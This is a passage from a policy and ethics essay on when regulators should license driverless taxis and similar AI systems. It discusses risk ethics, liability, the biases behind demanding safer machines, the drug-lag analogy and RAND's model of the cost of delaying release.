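If you judge by prior risk, you should now let Zeta die, although the only change is that you can't see her. Rüger cannot accept this. Frick's defenders could say that the hostages would all make the same choice if asked beforehand. But a developer could exploit the approach by never finding out whom its system endangers. If testing might reveal that a car fails to detect people in wheelchairs, not testing would keep the victims anonymous and their complaints weak.

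Judging by outcomes also has a problem, which Endörfer (2025) illustrates with air travel in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. If planes fly, falling debris will sooner or later maim somebody on the ground who never flies. That person's complaint is stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train, so it seems we must ground every plane. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues more generally that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid nearly everything people do, because almost any activity puts someone at risk.

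This kind of ban doesn't apply to the taxis because somebody will die whether or not the regulator licenses them, so the worst complaint is the same either way. But contractualists can't tell her that six deaths are better than ten unless they let numbers break the tie, as Scanlon was willing to do. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* offers a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

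Endörfer also argues that judging by prior risk can't explain what we owe to victims afterwards. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris. His chance of being hit was one in a million. If his only complaint was about that risk, he was owed one dollar in advance, for an injury that would normally justify $1 million in compensation. Endörfer rightly calls this callous. He thinks contractualists who judge by outcomes could accept many risky activities if the victims were properly compensated. That is persuasive for a lost arm, but when a pedestrian is killed, payment may help her children and can't compensate her.

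### No group worse off

A European Commission expert group proposed a more practical rule in 2020. Koopman and Widen report that it recommended that automated vehicles not increase the risk to any category of road user, even if total harm falls. It also suggested that the cars should behave in ways that reduce existing inequalities of risk. *Ten Times Safer*, from the Changing Lanes newsletter, demands a very large overall improvement and adds a similar safeguard. A system could not do worse than human drivers in any setting it is designed for, so a company couldn't hide dangerous driving in one neighbourhood behind a good average.

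The rule would reject Goodall's car as it stands, but the developer might be able to change the design. Suppose making the car slow down near crossings would eliminate the 100 extra pedestrian deaths but reduce the number of occupants saved from 1,000 to 950. The net number of lives saved would then rise from 900 to 950. If the slower car saved only 700 occupants, following the rule would protect pedestrians but lead to 200 more deaths overall than the original design.

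At the extreme, the rule would make the regulator reject a system that caused one additional death in one group, however many lives it saved in the others. The result also depends on how finely she divides people up. Pedestrians as a whole may be safer while pedestrians over 80 on unlit roads are not, and if she makes the categories small enough, some group will do worse by chance alone. So she needs to fix the categories in advance and make them large enough to measure. The rule works better as a reason to redesign a system than as a reason to reject one that nobody can improve.

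### Offsetting in court

A pedestrian injured by a taxi can sue, and the company may want credit for everyone it didn't injure. In *Offsetting Benefits*, the law professors Porat and Posner (2014) examine when the law allows this. If an act does 100 of harm and 80 of good, its net harm is 20. In their view, the wrongdoer should generally bear a cost of 20, because having to pay 100 would make people too reluctant to do things whose benefits nearly equal or even far exceed the harm.

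American courts sometimes subtract benefits to the victim from the damages she can recover. A surgeon who loses patients because of a false accusation, but earns large lecture fees from the publicity, can recover only the difference. Courts rarely subtract benefits to other people. A driver who hits a pedestrian while rushing a passenger with a heart attack to hospital can't deduct the value of saving the passenger's life from what he owes the pedestrian. A drug company whose product unexpectedly harms some patients and helps others probably can't deduct the benefits to those it helped either.

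Porat and Posner think courts should offset benefits against harms more often than they do. One condition they set is that the wrongful act must have made the benefit more likely. A careless driver who injures a woman on her way to the airport can't claim credit when her plane crashes without her, because careless driving is just as likely to make people miss safe flights.

This condition defeats most claims a taxi company could make. If one of its cars runs a red light and kills someone, running the light saved nobody. The fleet saves lives through its good driving, all of which the company could have had without the mistake. The claim is stronger when the harm and the benefit have the same source. For example, a car that brakes very early may avoid hitting many pedestrians but get hit from behind a little more often. Courts already handle such cases by asking whether the company was negligent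 at all. In a 1940 case that Porat and Posner cite, a loud noise on the line injured a telephone customer. The court found no negligence, because the noise came from precautions that protected bystanders from electrocution.

Once a court finds negligence, though, it no longer counts the benefits to others when it calculates liability. Porat's *Offsetting Risks* (2007) gives the example of a negligent choice that raises one risk by 500 and lowers another by 400. The injurer is liable for the full 500, five times the net increase in risk.

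Koopman and Widen would keep the fleet's safety record out of court. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver", so that a victim can sue the manufacturer for negligent driving much as she would sue a human driver. Under the test in their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court can find the computer negligent whenever it was less careful than an attentive, unimpaired human would have been in similar circumstances. The manufacturer could still argue that the victim was partly to blame.

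This proposal separates the regulator's decision from the court's. The regulator uses totals to decide whether a city is better off with the fleet. The court decides what the company owes one injured person, who is no less injured because the company's other cars drove well. The company pays nothing for a crash that a reasonable driver couldn't have avoided, so the proposal is less strict than it may sound. Its weakness is that computers and people make different mistakes. The company would pay for every crash that an attentive person would easily have avoided, but get no credit for preventing crashes that only a computer could have avoided.

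### Would full liability deter a life-saving technology?

Even if the company had to pay for all six deaths, the cost might be manageable. Goodall cites a US transport department figure of $9.4 million, from 2015, for the value of preventing one death. (He adds that this doesn't entitle anyone to pay $9.4 million and kill somebody.) Using it as a rough guide to damages, over the billion miles that the fleet drives each year:

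Fleet: 6 × $9.4 million ÷ 1 billion miles ≈ 5.6 cents a mile

Human drivers: 10 × $9.4 million ÷ 1 billion miles = 9.4 cents a mile

If human drivers also paid in full, liability would favour the taxis, because they kill fewer people. Liability holds back the safer option only when its competitors don't pay for the harm they do. Many American drivers have far too little insurance to cover a death. If human drivers paid $1 million per death on average, liability would cost them only 1 cent a mile, 4.6 cents less than the fleet, which is a small difference next to a taxi fare. If juries awarded $100 million for each death a robot caused, the fleet's cost would rise to 60 cents a mile, which might well keep it out of some cities.

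Cheap services are more vulnerable to full liability. Utah's prescription-renewal system charges $4. Suppose such a system caused one death in every million renewals and prevented five. At $9.4 million a death, liability would cost $9.40 per renewal, more than twice the price, and the company would have to close or charge much more. Some patients would then stop taking their medicine, mostly because they couldn't afford the higher price, so full liability could lead to more deaths in a case like this.

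That isn't a good reason to pay the victims less. Porat and Posner point out that a wrongdoer can pay the victim the full 100 and recover 80 from the people who benefited. The company can't bill pedestrians who don't know that a taxi spared them, but a government could pay on their behalf, with a subsidy for each death that the system prevents. Or it could compensate victims from a common fund, as the United States does for vaccine injuries with a tax on each dose. A fund would weaken the company's incentive to be careful. A subsidy would preserve that incentive, but it would depend on an estimate of how many people would have died otherwise. A company that earned money for every death below the human rate would have a strong financial interest in comparing itself with bad drivers.

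## Is it a bias to demand more of machines than of people?

Even if the taxi company compensated every victim in full, many people would want its cars to be several times safer than human drivers before allowing them on the road. Psychologists have found biases that could produce this demand, but there are also good reasons for a stricter standard. Someone who says he doesn't trust the machine may be influenced by bias, good reasons or both.

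### Keeping what you have

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs because it is current. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and could invest in a high-risk or a moderate-risk company. The high-risk company was chosen by 40 percent of students when the inheritance was cash, 56 percent when it already included shares in that company, and 37 percent when it included shares in the moderate-risk one. Students were told that switching would cost almost nothing.

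Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised all their results with a pair of equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option on neutral terms:

Share when it is the status quo: 0.17 + 0.83N

Share when something else is the status quo: 0.83N

An option that half of people would choose when it is described neutrally is chosen by about 59 percent when it is described as the status quo. That difference could decide a close vote on driverless taxis, but it would rarely win a majority for an option that hardly anyone liked.

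These were unpaid answers to hypothetical questions, but most of the results have held up. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the decisions with 627 people and found strong support for the bias in three. The fourth, about the colour of a car, showed no substantial effect.

### Refusing the vaccine

Licensing the taxis is also an action, and people often judge harm caused by their actions more severely than equal or greater harm that they allow. Psychologists call this omission bias. In the classic experiment, reported in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (first published in 1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but killed some children itself. Participants were asked how many deaths from the vaccine they would tolerate before refusing it for their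 own child.

Any number below ten makes the child safer. Yet Baron and Ritov (1994) recall in *Reference points and omission bias* that most people gave answers well below nine. These reluctant respondents would tolerate about five on average, and some would accept no risk at all. The taxi fleet, with six deaths against ten, would narrowly exceed the average reluctant parent's limit.

The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. This suggests that people were partly objecting to killing some children to save others, an objection many moral philosophers take seriously. But it doesn't justify a parent's reluctance, because a parent has one child to protect and can halve that child's risk of dying. It is a better reason for the regulator to hesitate, since her licence would save some people and kill others.

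Researchers still argue about how general omission bias is. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that it explains parents' reluctance to vaccinate. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020) found no evidence that it affects how people perceive and remember information about vaccines. But FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* lists a successful replication, with 313 people, of an older experiment in which people judged harmful acts more immoral than harmful omissions.

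Refusing a new licence preserves the status quo and is an omission, so status quo bias and omission bias both favour refusing the taxis. Once the taxis are running, a ban would be an act that changes the status quo, so both biases would favour keeping them.

### Watching a machine make mistakes

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business-school students had done, using information from their applications, and had a statistical model make the same predictions. In the first of five studies, 361 people saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own earned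 $1.38.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who were shown both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it. The effect also appeared when people predicted which US states had the most airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human's mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

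Some loss of confidence is sensible, because anyone who expected the model to be nearly perfect has learned something by watching it miss. The mistake is to then choose a forecaster that misses by more. The effect is famous, but its size is somewhat uncertain, because Dietvorst and colleagues mention some weaker results in similar studies they had run earlier. They repeated one of the airline studies with 1,036 people to make sure that its result wasn't due to chance.

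*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm, so they don't distrust algorithms in general. This is compatible with the earlier studies, in which participants who hadn't seen the model err were more confident in it than in human forecasts. With driverless cars, the public mostly sees the errors, because the news reports crashes but not the occasions when a driverless taxi stopped in time.

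*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested how much of the aversion is status quo bias. The 594 participants read about a college where either an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Some were told that colleges had long used human officers for this work, and others that they had long used algorithms. The table gives the share who would still recommend the type of decision-maker that had made the mistakes.

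| Who made the mistakes | Humans usually do the job | Algorithms usually do the job |
|---|---|---|
| **Human officer** | 55% | 18% |
| **Algorithm** | 11% | 19% |

Making algorithms the convention closed the gap between the two. But people forgave a conventional human much more readily than a conventional algorithm. The erring officer in the left-hand column got 55 percent, while the erring algorithm in the right-hand column got 19, so a preference for whatever was conventional doesn't fully explain the results. People also read in the story that colleges depended on the conventional method and that the alternative took time and money to develop, which are fair reasons to keep the conventional method. Tariq and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, so the result needs repeating.

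### How safe do people say the cars must be?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. One group answered about human-driven cars and the other about self-driving cars. The researchers compared the levels of risk that equal shares of each group would accept, and concluded that people required self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found a similar ratio for deaths in South Korea. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

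The invented taxi fleet is only 1.7 times as safe as the average driver, so it doesn't meet the demand. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers when measured by injury crashes, which comfortably meets the demand in both countries. Nobody knows yet whether they meet it for deaths.

These surveys are a poor guide to what people tolerate in practice. Half of the South Koreans asked about human drivers would accept at most one death a year per 100,000 people. The actual rate was 8.5, and South Koreans still drive. Another limitation, according to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), is that researchers usually ask people how risky they find automated cars but seldom ask how risky they find the drivers around them. The paper cites evidence that pedestrians and cyclists view automated cars more favourably than regular drivers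 do.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three studies with 4,566 people to investigate why people demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. They attribute this to algorithm aversion and the "better-than-average effect", people's tendency to overrate their own driving. Participants who considered themselves safer drivers required more safety from the car.

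Part of that belief may be correct. Sober drivers in the regulator's city are safer than average, with 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles compared with 1.0 for all drivers, so a sober driver is right to want a taxi that beats 0.7. But that taxi would need to be only about 1.4 times as safe as the average driver. If she wrongly believes her own rate is 0.3, she will turn down the fleet, whose rate is 0.6, and be less safe driving herself. However well she drives, that is no reason to keep other people out of the taxis, because she is safer when drunk people take one instead of driving.

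In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that people will keep asking after each bad robotaxi crash whether they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the cars almost no credit for crashes that never happened.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They had in mind people who oppose using medicine to make humans more intelligent. The test has four steps:

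1. Someone says that raising a certain quantity, such as intelligence, would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would be good.
3. If they say that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best one.
4. They then owe an explanation of why it is. If they have none, one should suspect status quo bias.

Xiao and colleagues cite a car-insurance example that comes close to a real-life version. When Pennsylvania drivers could save money by giving up part of their right to sue, 75 percent kept the full right. New Jersey drivers started with the limited right, and only 20 percent paid more for the full one. Unless people in the two neighbouring states wanted very different things, many must have preferred whichever arrangement they already had.

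For the taxis, the quantity is the share of driving that machines do. In most cities that share is close to zero, so an opponent can consistently say that zero is best, and the simple test won't detect any bias. Bostrom and Ord have a second version for harder cases, which might be adapted to the taxis as follows. A virus slows everyone's reactions, and human drivers become so dangerous that the city hands all driving to the fleet, which kills six people a year. Ten years later the virus disappears. Would anyone bring back human drivers, knowing that they would kill ten a year?

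People who enjoy driving might. Someone who wouldn't, but opposes the fleet today, has to identify a relevant difference between the two situations.

One difference is the disruption of the transition. After the virus, the city has already retrained its taxi drivers and everyone has learned how the cars behave. Today's regulator still has to deal with that disruption, but it happens only once, while the benefit recurs. If confusion in the first year caused 12 extra deaths, a fleet that saved four lives a year would offset them in three years. Disruption is therefore a better argument for going slowly, or for compensating taxi drivers, than for refusing permanently. Asking which system to choose for a new city that has neither removes the transition from the comparison.

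Another real difference is that today's regulator has more uncertainty than the city in the story, which has ten years of data. Suppose she thinks the fleet is equally likely to kill three people a year or nine. She should expect six deaths, and even the worse figure is below ten. If she thinks it is equally likely to kill two or 22, she should expect 12, and she has a good reason to refuse or to start with a few cars. But this reason weakens as evidence accumulates. A critic who wanted cars to be five times as safe before Waymo had driven a mile, and still wants exactly that after 271 million miles, probably has a reason besides uncertainty.

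### Reasons to ask for more

One reason to ask more of machines is that they are easier to correct than people. A regulator who tells human drivers to be more careful around school buses will change some of their habits, whereas a company can correct a fault in all its self-driving cars with one update. It makes sense to demand a repair from whoever can make it, but that doesn't mean the cars should stay off the road until every fault is gone.

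Machines also fail in ways that people don't yet understand well, whereas a pedestrian who sees a driver looking at his phone knows to wait. Koopman thinks an inattentive person might have made some of the mistakes made by the Cruise car that dragged a woman along the street in 2023. But he says any reasonable driver would have remembered running her over and stayed put. A test designed around human mistakes could easily miss a fault like that, and the same fault might be in every car in the fleet. That justifies wider testing and a safety margin until the failures are better known.

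Accountability is a different sort of reason to demand more of machines. The threat of prison makes some drivers more careful, but it has no effect on software, so the pressure has to fall on the company. Companies can conceal what happened in a crash, as Cruise did. This is a strong argument for compulsory crash reports and for letting victims sue, but a regulator can't use it to decide how many deaths to accept.

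The argument that robotaxis should meet a higher standard because pedestrians never consented to them is weaker than it looks, since pedestrians never consented to drunk drivers either. Motorists impose roughly similar risks on one another, whereas a taxi company puts people at risk for profit and its shareholders may live elsewhere. That is a reason to demand more of the company than of a private motorist, but it applies equally to a taxi company that employs human drivers.

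### Should the same rules apply?

Philosophers debating double standards have focused mainly on explanations. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A judge who refuses bail gives her reasons, but nobody can look into her brain to check that she acted on them. Zerilli and his colleagues think algorithmic decisions should generally have to be explained in the same way, in terms of reasons and aims, without revealing all the algorithm's inner workings.

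Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend a double standard for certain situations, and automated driving is among their concerns. After a crash, "She thought the road was clear" explains a good deal about a human driver, because we know how people look at roads. The same explanation for software leaves open whether the cause was, say, a dirty sensor or training data that contained no wheelchairs, and engineers need to know which before they can fix it. Zerilli and his colleagues have the better case when a defendant wants to know why he was refused bail, but it is reasonable to demand more from the machine when the aim is to prevent the next crash, because the answer is more useful there.

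In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues more broadly that the law should not discriminate between people and AI when they do the same task, a principle he calls legal neutrality. This would sometimes help AI. If a company's software drove more safely than people, Abbott would hold the company liable for negligence, as human drivers are, instead of applying the stricter rules for defective products. Neutrality could also take away an advantage AI has now, since American employers pay payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on a machine that replaces the worker. Once machines were reliably safer, Abbott would judge human drivers by the machines' standard.

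In *Regulators Should Treat AI Like Employees to Avoid Stifling Innovation*, the lawyers Gesser, Patterson and colleagues make a similar suggestion for businesses. They point out that companies vet most new staff lightly and reserve long background checks for people in sensitive jobs, and they want regulators to sort AI systems by risk in the same way.

Neutrality between people and machines is attractive as a rule about how much harm to tolerate, because a pedestrian's death is equally bad whether a person or software was driving. It works less well as a rule about how much evidence to require. A short driving test is enough to license an 18-year-old because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. Someone who can park, merge and stop at a red light can almost certainly also recognise a child in a Halloween costume, but software that passed the same test might not. Holding both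 to the same level of risk can therefore require much more testing of the software.

### Telling the two apart

A person with a reason for a stricter standard can usually say how much stricter it should be, or what would change their mind. The sober driver's reason supports a car 1.4 times as safe as the average, and someone worried about unfamiliar failures should relax as the record grows. If they still insist on a car five times as safe after those concerns have been met, bias is a likely explanation, though not the only one. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates people who think an algorithm is less able from people who dislike choosing one. The first group can be wrong about the facts, but the second may not be making a mistake, for example if they want a human being to sentence them. It is harder to see a similar reason to prefer a crash caused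 by a human driver.

Even a regulator who thinks the public is biased has to include its reaction in her forecast. Suppose that licensing the fleet now would save four lives a year for two years, until a gruesome crash led voters to ban all driverless taxis for another two. If a better fleet would have saved six lives in each year of the ban, licensing early would save eight lives but lose 12. She would need evidence that a backlash was likely, because a company's rivals could predict one for any new product.

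Bias can also favour machines. If driverless taxis become the normal way to travel, people may forgive their crashes as they now forgive those of human drivers, and a city could keep an old fleet for years after a safer alternative became available.

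## When does waiting for safer AI cost more than it saves?

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a useful one. Suppose the taxi regulator keeps the fleet off the road for three years while the company improves it. If the fleet would have saved four lives a year, the delay leads to 12 more deaths. If it would have been more dangerous than the human drivers, the delay saves lives. She has to decide before she knows which is true. Drug regulators faced this problem long before anyone regulated AI.

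### The drug lag

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Peltzman also found that drugs the American Medical Association considered ineffective had a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before, which suggests that the missing drugs were not just useless ones. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

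Nobody can examine drugs that never appeared, which weakens the argument. New drugs also became rarer in other countries, so the law may not explain the whole decline. However, Peltzman found that the American figure fell by 54 percent relative to Britain's.

Critics also complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited for medicines that patients abroad already had. For example, the FDA approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, 2015). The lag shrank after drug companies began paying fees in 1992 to fund faster reviews. The median time to approve an ordinary drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser also cite research linking longer reviews to fewer harmful reactions, and 16 of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999 later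 left the market. The agency evidently delays some good drugs and approves some harmful ones. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006) describes the evidence for the agency's own policies as weaker than the evidence it requires to approve a drug.

### Why nobody sees the victims of delay

Deaths caused by a new technology are easier to identify than deaths caused by delaying it. If an approved drug kills a patient, there is a record of the prescription and a doctor who can report the death, but nobody can tell whether a drug would have saved a patient who died waiting for its approval. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says that such patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". Similarly, federal investigators may reconstruct a fatal robotaxi crash second by second, but when a drunk driver kills someone in a city that has refused robotaxis, nobody investigates whether the driver would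 have taken one home.

Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad product than delaying a good one. Pandolfi reports in *The Invisible Graveyard* that Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he couldn't find any case of Congress investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings about drugs the agency had approved were too frequent to count. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, which is critical of the agency, argues that bad approvals get corrected because injuries from a product on sale eventually attract attention. A wrongly refused product leaves no such evidence, so the mistake isn't corrected the same way.

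Viscusi and Zeckhauser would count a death from a drug and a death from the lack of it equally. Zeckhauser describes using this rule when his wife had advanced breast cancer. A bone-marrow transplant carried a 4 percent risk of killing her, and her doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. But randomised trials later found that such transplants gave women with breast cancer little or no better survival than ordinary chemotherapy, so the doctors' estimate was probably too high, though the rule was reasonable. Many other women had the same treatment before the trial results came out, which shows that mistaken approvals can be slow to correct too. A treatment that kills a few patients can look like a success if most of the others would have recovered anyway.

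Nobody can count the victims of delay, so their number is also easy to exaggerate. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, disputes the claim that regulations slowing down robotaxis are killing people. Whether they are depends on the robotaxis' death rate, which has to be estimated. If the regulator's fleet has a death rate of 0.6, each year of delay leads to four more deaths, but if its true rate is 1.1, each year of delay prevents one.

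### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares letting people buy automated cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the results for 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

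In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020 and improve to 90 percent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting costs 520,000 lives. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work.)

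The 500 scenarios are not 500 pieces of evidence. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that the model doesn't predict how fast cars will improve or how many people will buy them. The user supplies those assumptions and the model works out the deaths. A small version makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put US road deaths in 2024 at 39,345, so suppose that human drivers alone would cause 400,000 deaths a decade. For each decade:

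Lives saved = 400,000 × automated share of driving × safety advantage

| Policy | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 10% of driving, 30% safer: 12,000 | 40%, 80% safer: 128,000 | 70%, 90% safer: 252,000 | 392,000 |
| **Wait ten years, slow sales** | 0 | 10%, 90% safer: 36,000 | 40%, 90% safer: 144,000 | 180,000 |
| **Wait ten years, fast sales** | 0 | 40%, 90% safer: 144,000 | 70%, 90% safer: 252,000 | 396,000 |

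Releasing the cars now saves 212,000 more lives than waiting if sales start slowly after the wait. Only 12,000 of those lives are saved in the first decade. The rest are saved later, when more automated cars are on the road because people started buying them sooner. If buyers would catch up at once after the wait, perhaps because they trust a car that is 90 percent safer, waiting saves slightly more lives.

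RAND's two scenarios depend on adoption in a similar way. Waiting delays nearly perfect cars by only about five years, from 2035 to 2040, but delays the first sales by 20 years.

The rows for waiting depend on the cars improving without public use. If the cars were only 50 percent safer after ten years, and stayed at that level for the second decade, waiting would save 332,000 lives even with fast sales, which is again fewer than early release would save. Kalra and Groves thought cars were unlikely to improve quickly without widespread deployment, since their software learns mainly from experience on the road.

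Waymo's record is evidence against that assumption. Its 271 million driverless miles are less than 0.01 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year, yet its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found an 81 percent reduction when Waymo's driverless cars had covered only about 50 million miles. So a company can get most of the improvement from a small service, supplemented by simulation and by tests with a person at the wheel. A car that has to work on every road in the country may need more experience than a taxi confined to a few cities, but companies still have options between selling cars to everyone and keeping them all off the road.

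### Releasing a system that is worse than people

The same arithmetic can justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose the cars are 30 percent more dangerous in the first decade, instead of 30 percent safer, and then improve as before. They cause 12,000 extra deaths in that decade, but early release still saves 368,000 lives in total, about twice as many as waiting with slow sales. Kalra and Groves mention the possibility of accepting small short-term risks for larger gains later.

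One objection is that people on the road now would bear the risk for people who use it later, although these are partly the same people. Spread over 340 million Americans, 12,000 deaths add about 35 in a million to each person's risk in the first decade, and the lives saved later reduce it by about 1,100 in a million. A healthy 30-year-old might well accept that trade, but an 85-year-old would take the extra risk and probably die before benefiting. People killed in the first decade would get no benefit.

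Medicine has a stricter rule. Viscusi and Zeckhauser strongly favour trying uncertain drugs, but they say ethics requires the early users to expect a benefit themselves. They reject giving a patient a drug that will probably harm him so that others can gain from the knowledge. Volunteers in some drug trials do accept risks for the sake of others, but unlike pedestrians, they sign a consent form.

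A more practical objection is that mass release is an unnecessarily dangerous way to learn. If the cars did 0.1 percent of the country's driving instead of 10 percent, they would cause about 120 extra deaths in the decade instead of 12,000. They would still cover 3.3 billion miles a year, about 12 times Waymo's entire record. Trained safety drivers ready to take over should reduce the deaths further. Anyone who wants to release a worse-than-human system on a large scale has to explain what developers would learn from it that they couldn't learn from a small, supervised fleet. There also needs to be some guarantee that the system will improve, since a company that already has its licence and its customers may lose interest in expensive repairs.

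### Uber and Cruise

Safety drivers can fail to prevent crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. The company stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020.

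The case matters to the RAND model because a crash could lead to a ban on everyone's cars. Kalra herself warned that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cost more lives than anything else. She thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the small model, suppose that early release leads to a ban for the whole second decade, after which sales start again from 10 percent of driving. Early release then saves only 48,000 lives:

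12,000 + 0 + 36,000 = 48,000

Waiting with slow sales saves 180,000. If we assume that the later cars run no risk of such a ban, early release is still the better choice unless its own risk of one is above about 62 percent.

So far, governments have punished the company responsible and left its competitors alone. Nine months after Herzberg's death, Waymo began charging passengers in the same state, in the Phoenix suburbs. When a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous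 Vehicles, Part I*.

Two cases can't rule out a wider backlash, particularly once robotaxis are common enough for most voters to have an opinion. They also don't show how the public would treat a careful company, because Uber's and Cruise's wrongdoing went beyond having a crash. The 2025 collision in Tempe, in which a motorcyclist died after hitting the back of a Waymo, is a better test, and Waymo continued its service in the area. If people mainly punish negligence and concealment, a company can reduce the risk of a backlash by supervising its tests and telling regulators the truth, without waiting until its cars are nearly perfect.

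### When is waiting worth it?

RAND's comparison assumes that everyone knows how safe the cars are on the day of release. Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that nobody will know this. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each of which happens on average once in 100 million miles. A developer who collects 100 million miles of data will probably miss about 18 of them, because each has a 37 percent chance of not turning up. Once the cars are on the road, one of those 18 kinds of event will occur about every 5.6 million miles.

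Kalra and Paddock showed that a test fleet of 100 cars would take over a decade to measure its death rate, so a regulator who waits for proof from test-driving may wait a long time and learn little. Koopman and Wagner would let a company release its cars when the evidence gives good reason to expect them to be safe enough, provided that the company then keeps looking for faults. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a company that investigates every one can find a fault before it causes a death.

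Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty can be a reason to try something. For example, a patient might have to choose between two treatments on two occasions. The familiar one works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to have any success rate from zero to 100 percent. If he tries the new one first and switches back if it fails, he can expect 1.08 successes, against 1.00 with the familiar treatment. The gain comes entirely from being able to switch, since he could also expect only 1.00 if he had to use the new treatment both times.

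The taxi regulator can use the same reasoning. Suppose she thinks the fleet is equally likely to kill three people a year or 15, while human drivers kill ten. She should expect nine deaths, so the fleet saves one life a year on average. Suppose also that a year of public service, or a year-long study without passengers, would reveal which figure is right. Over ten years, the expected number of lives saved is:

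License now, withdraw if it is dangerous: 1 + 9 × (½ × 7) = 32.5

Study for a year, then decide: 9 × (½ × 7) = 31.5

License now, with no way to withdraw: 10 × 1 = 10

She loses a little by waiting if she can take the licence back. But waiting a year saves more than three times as many lives if she can't, perhaps because the city will have sold its buses and its taxi drivers will have found other work. Every death is irreversible, including the deaths that delay causes, so the decision depends on whether she could still stop the fleet after learning that it was dangerous.

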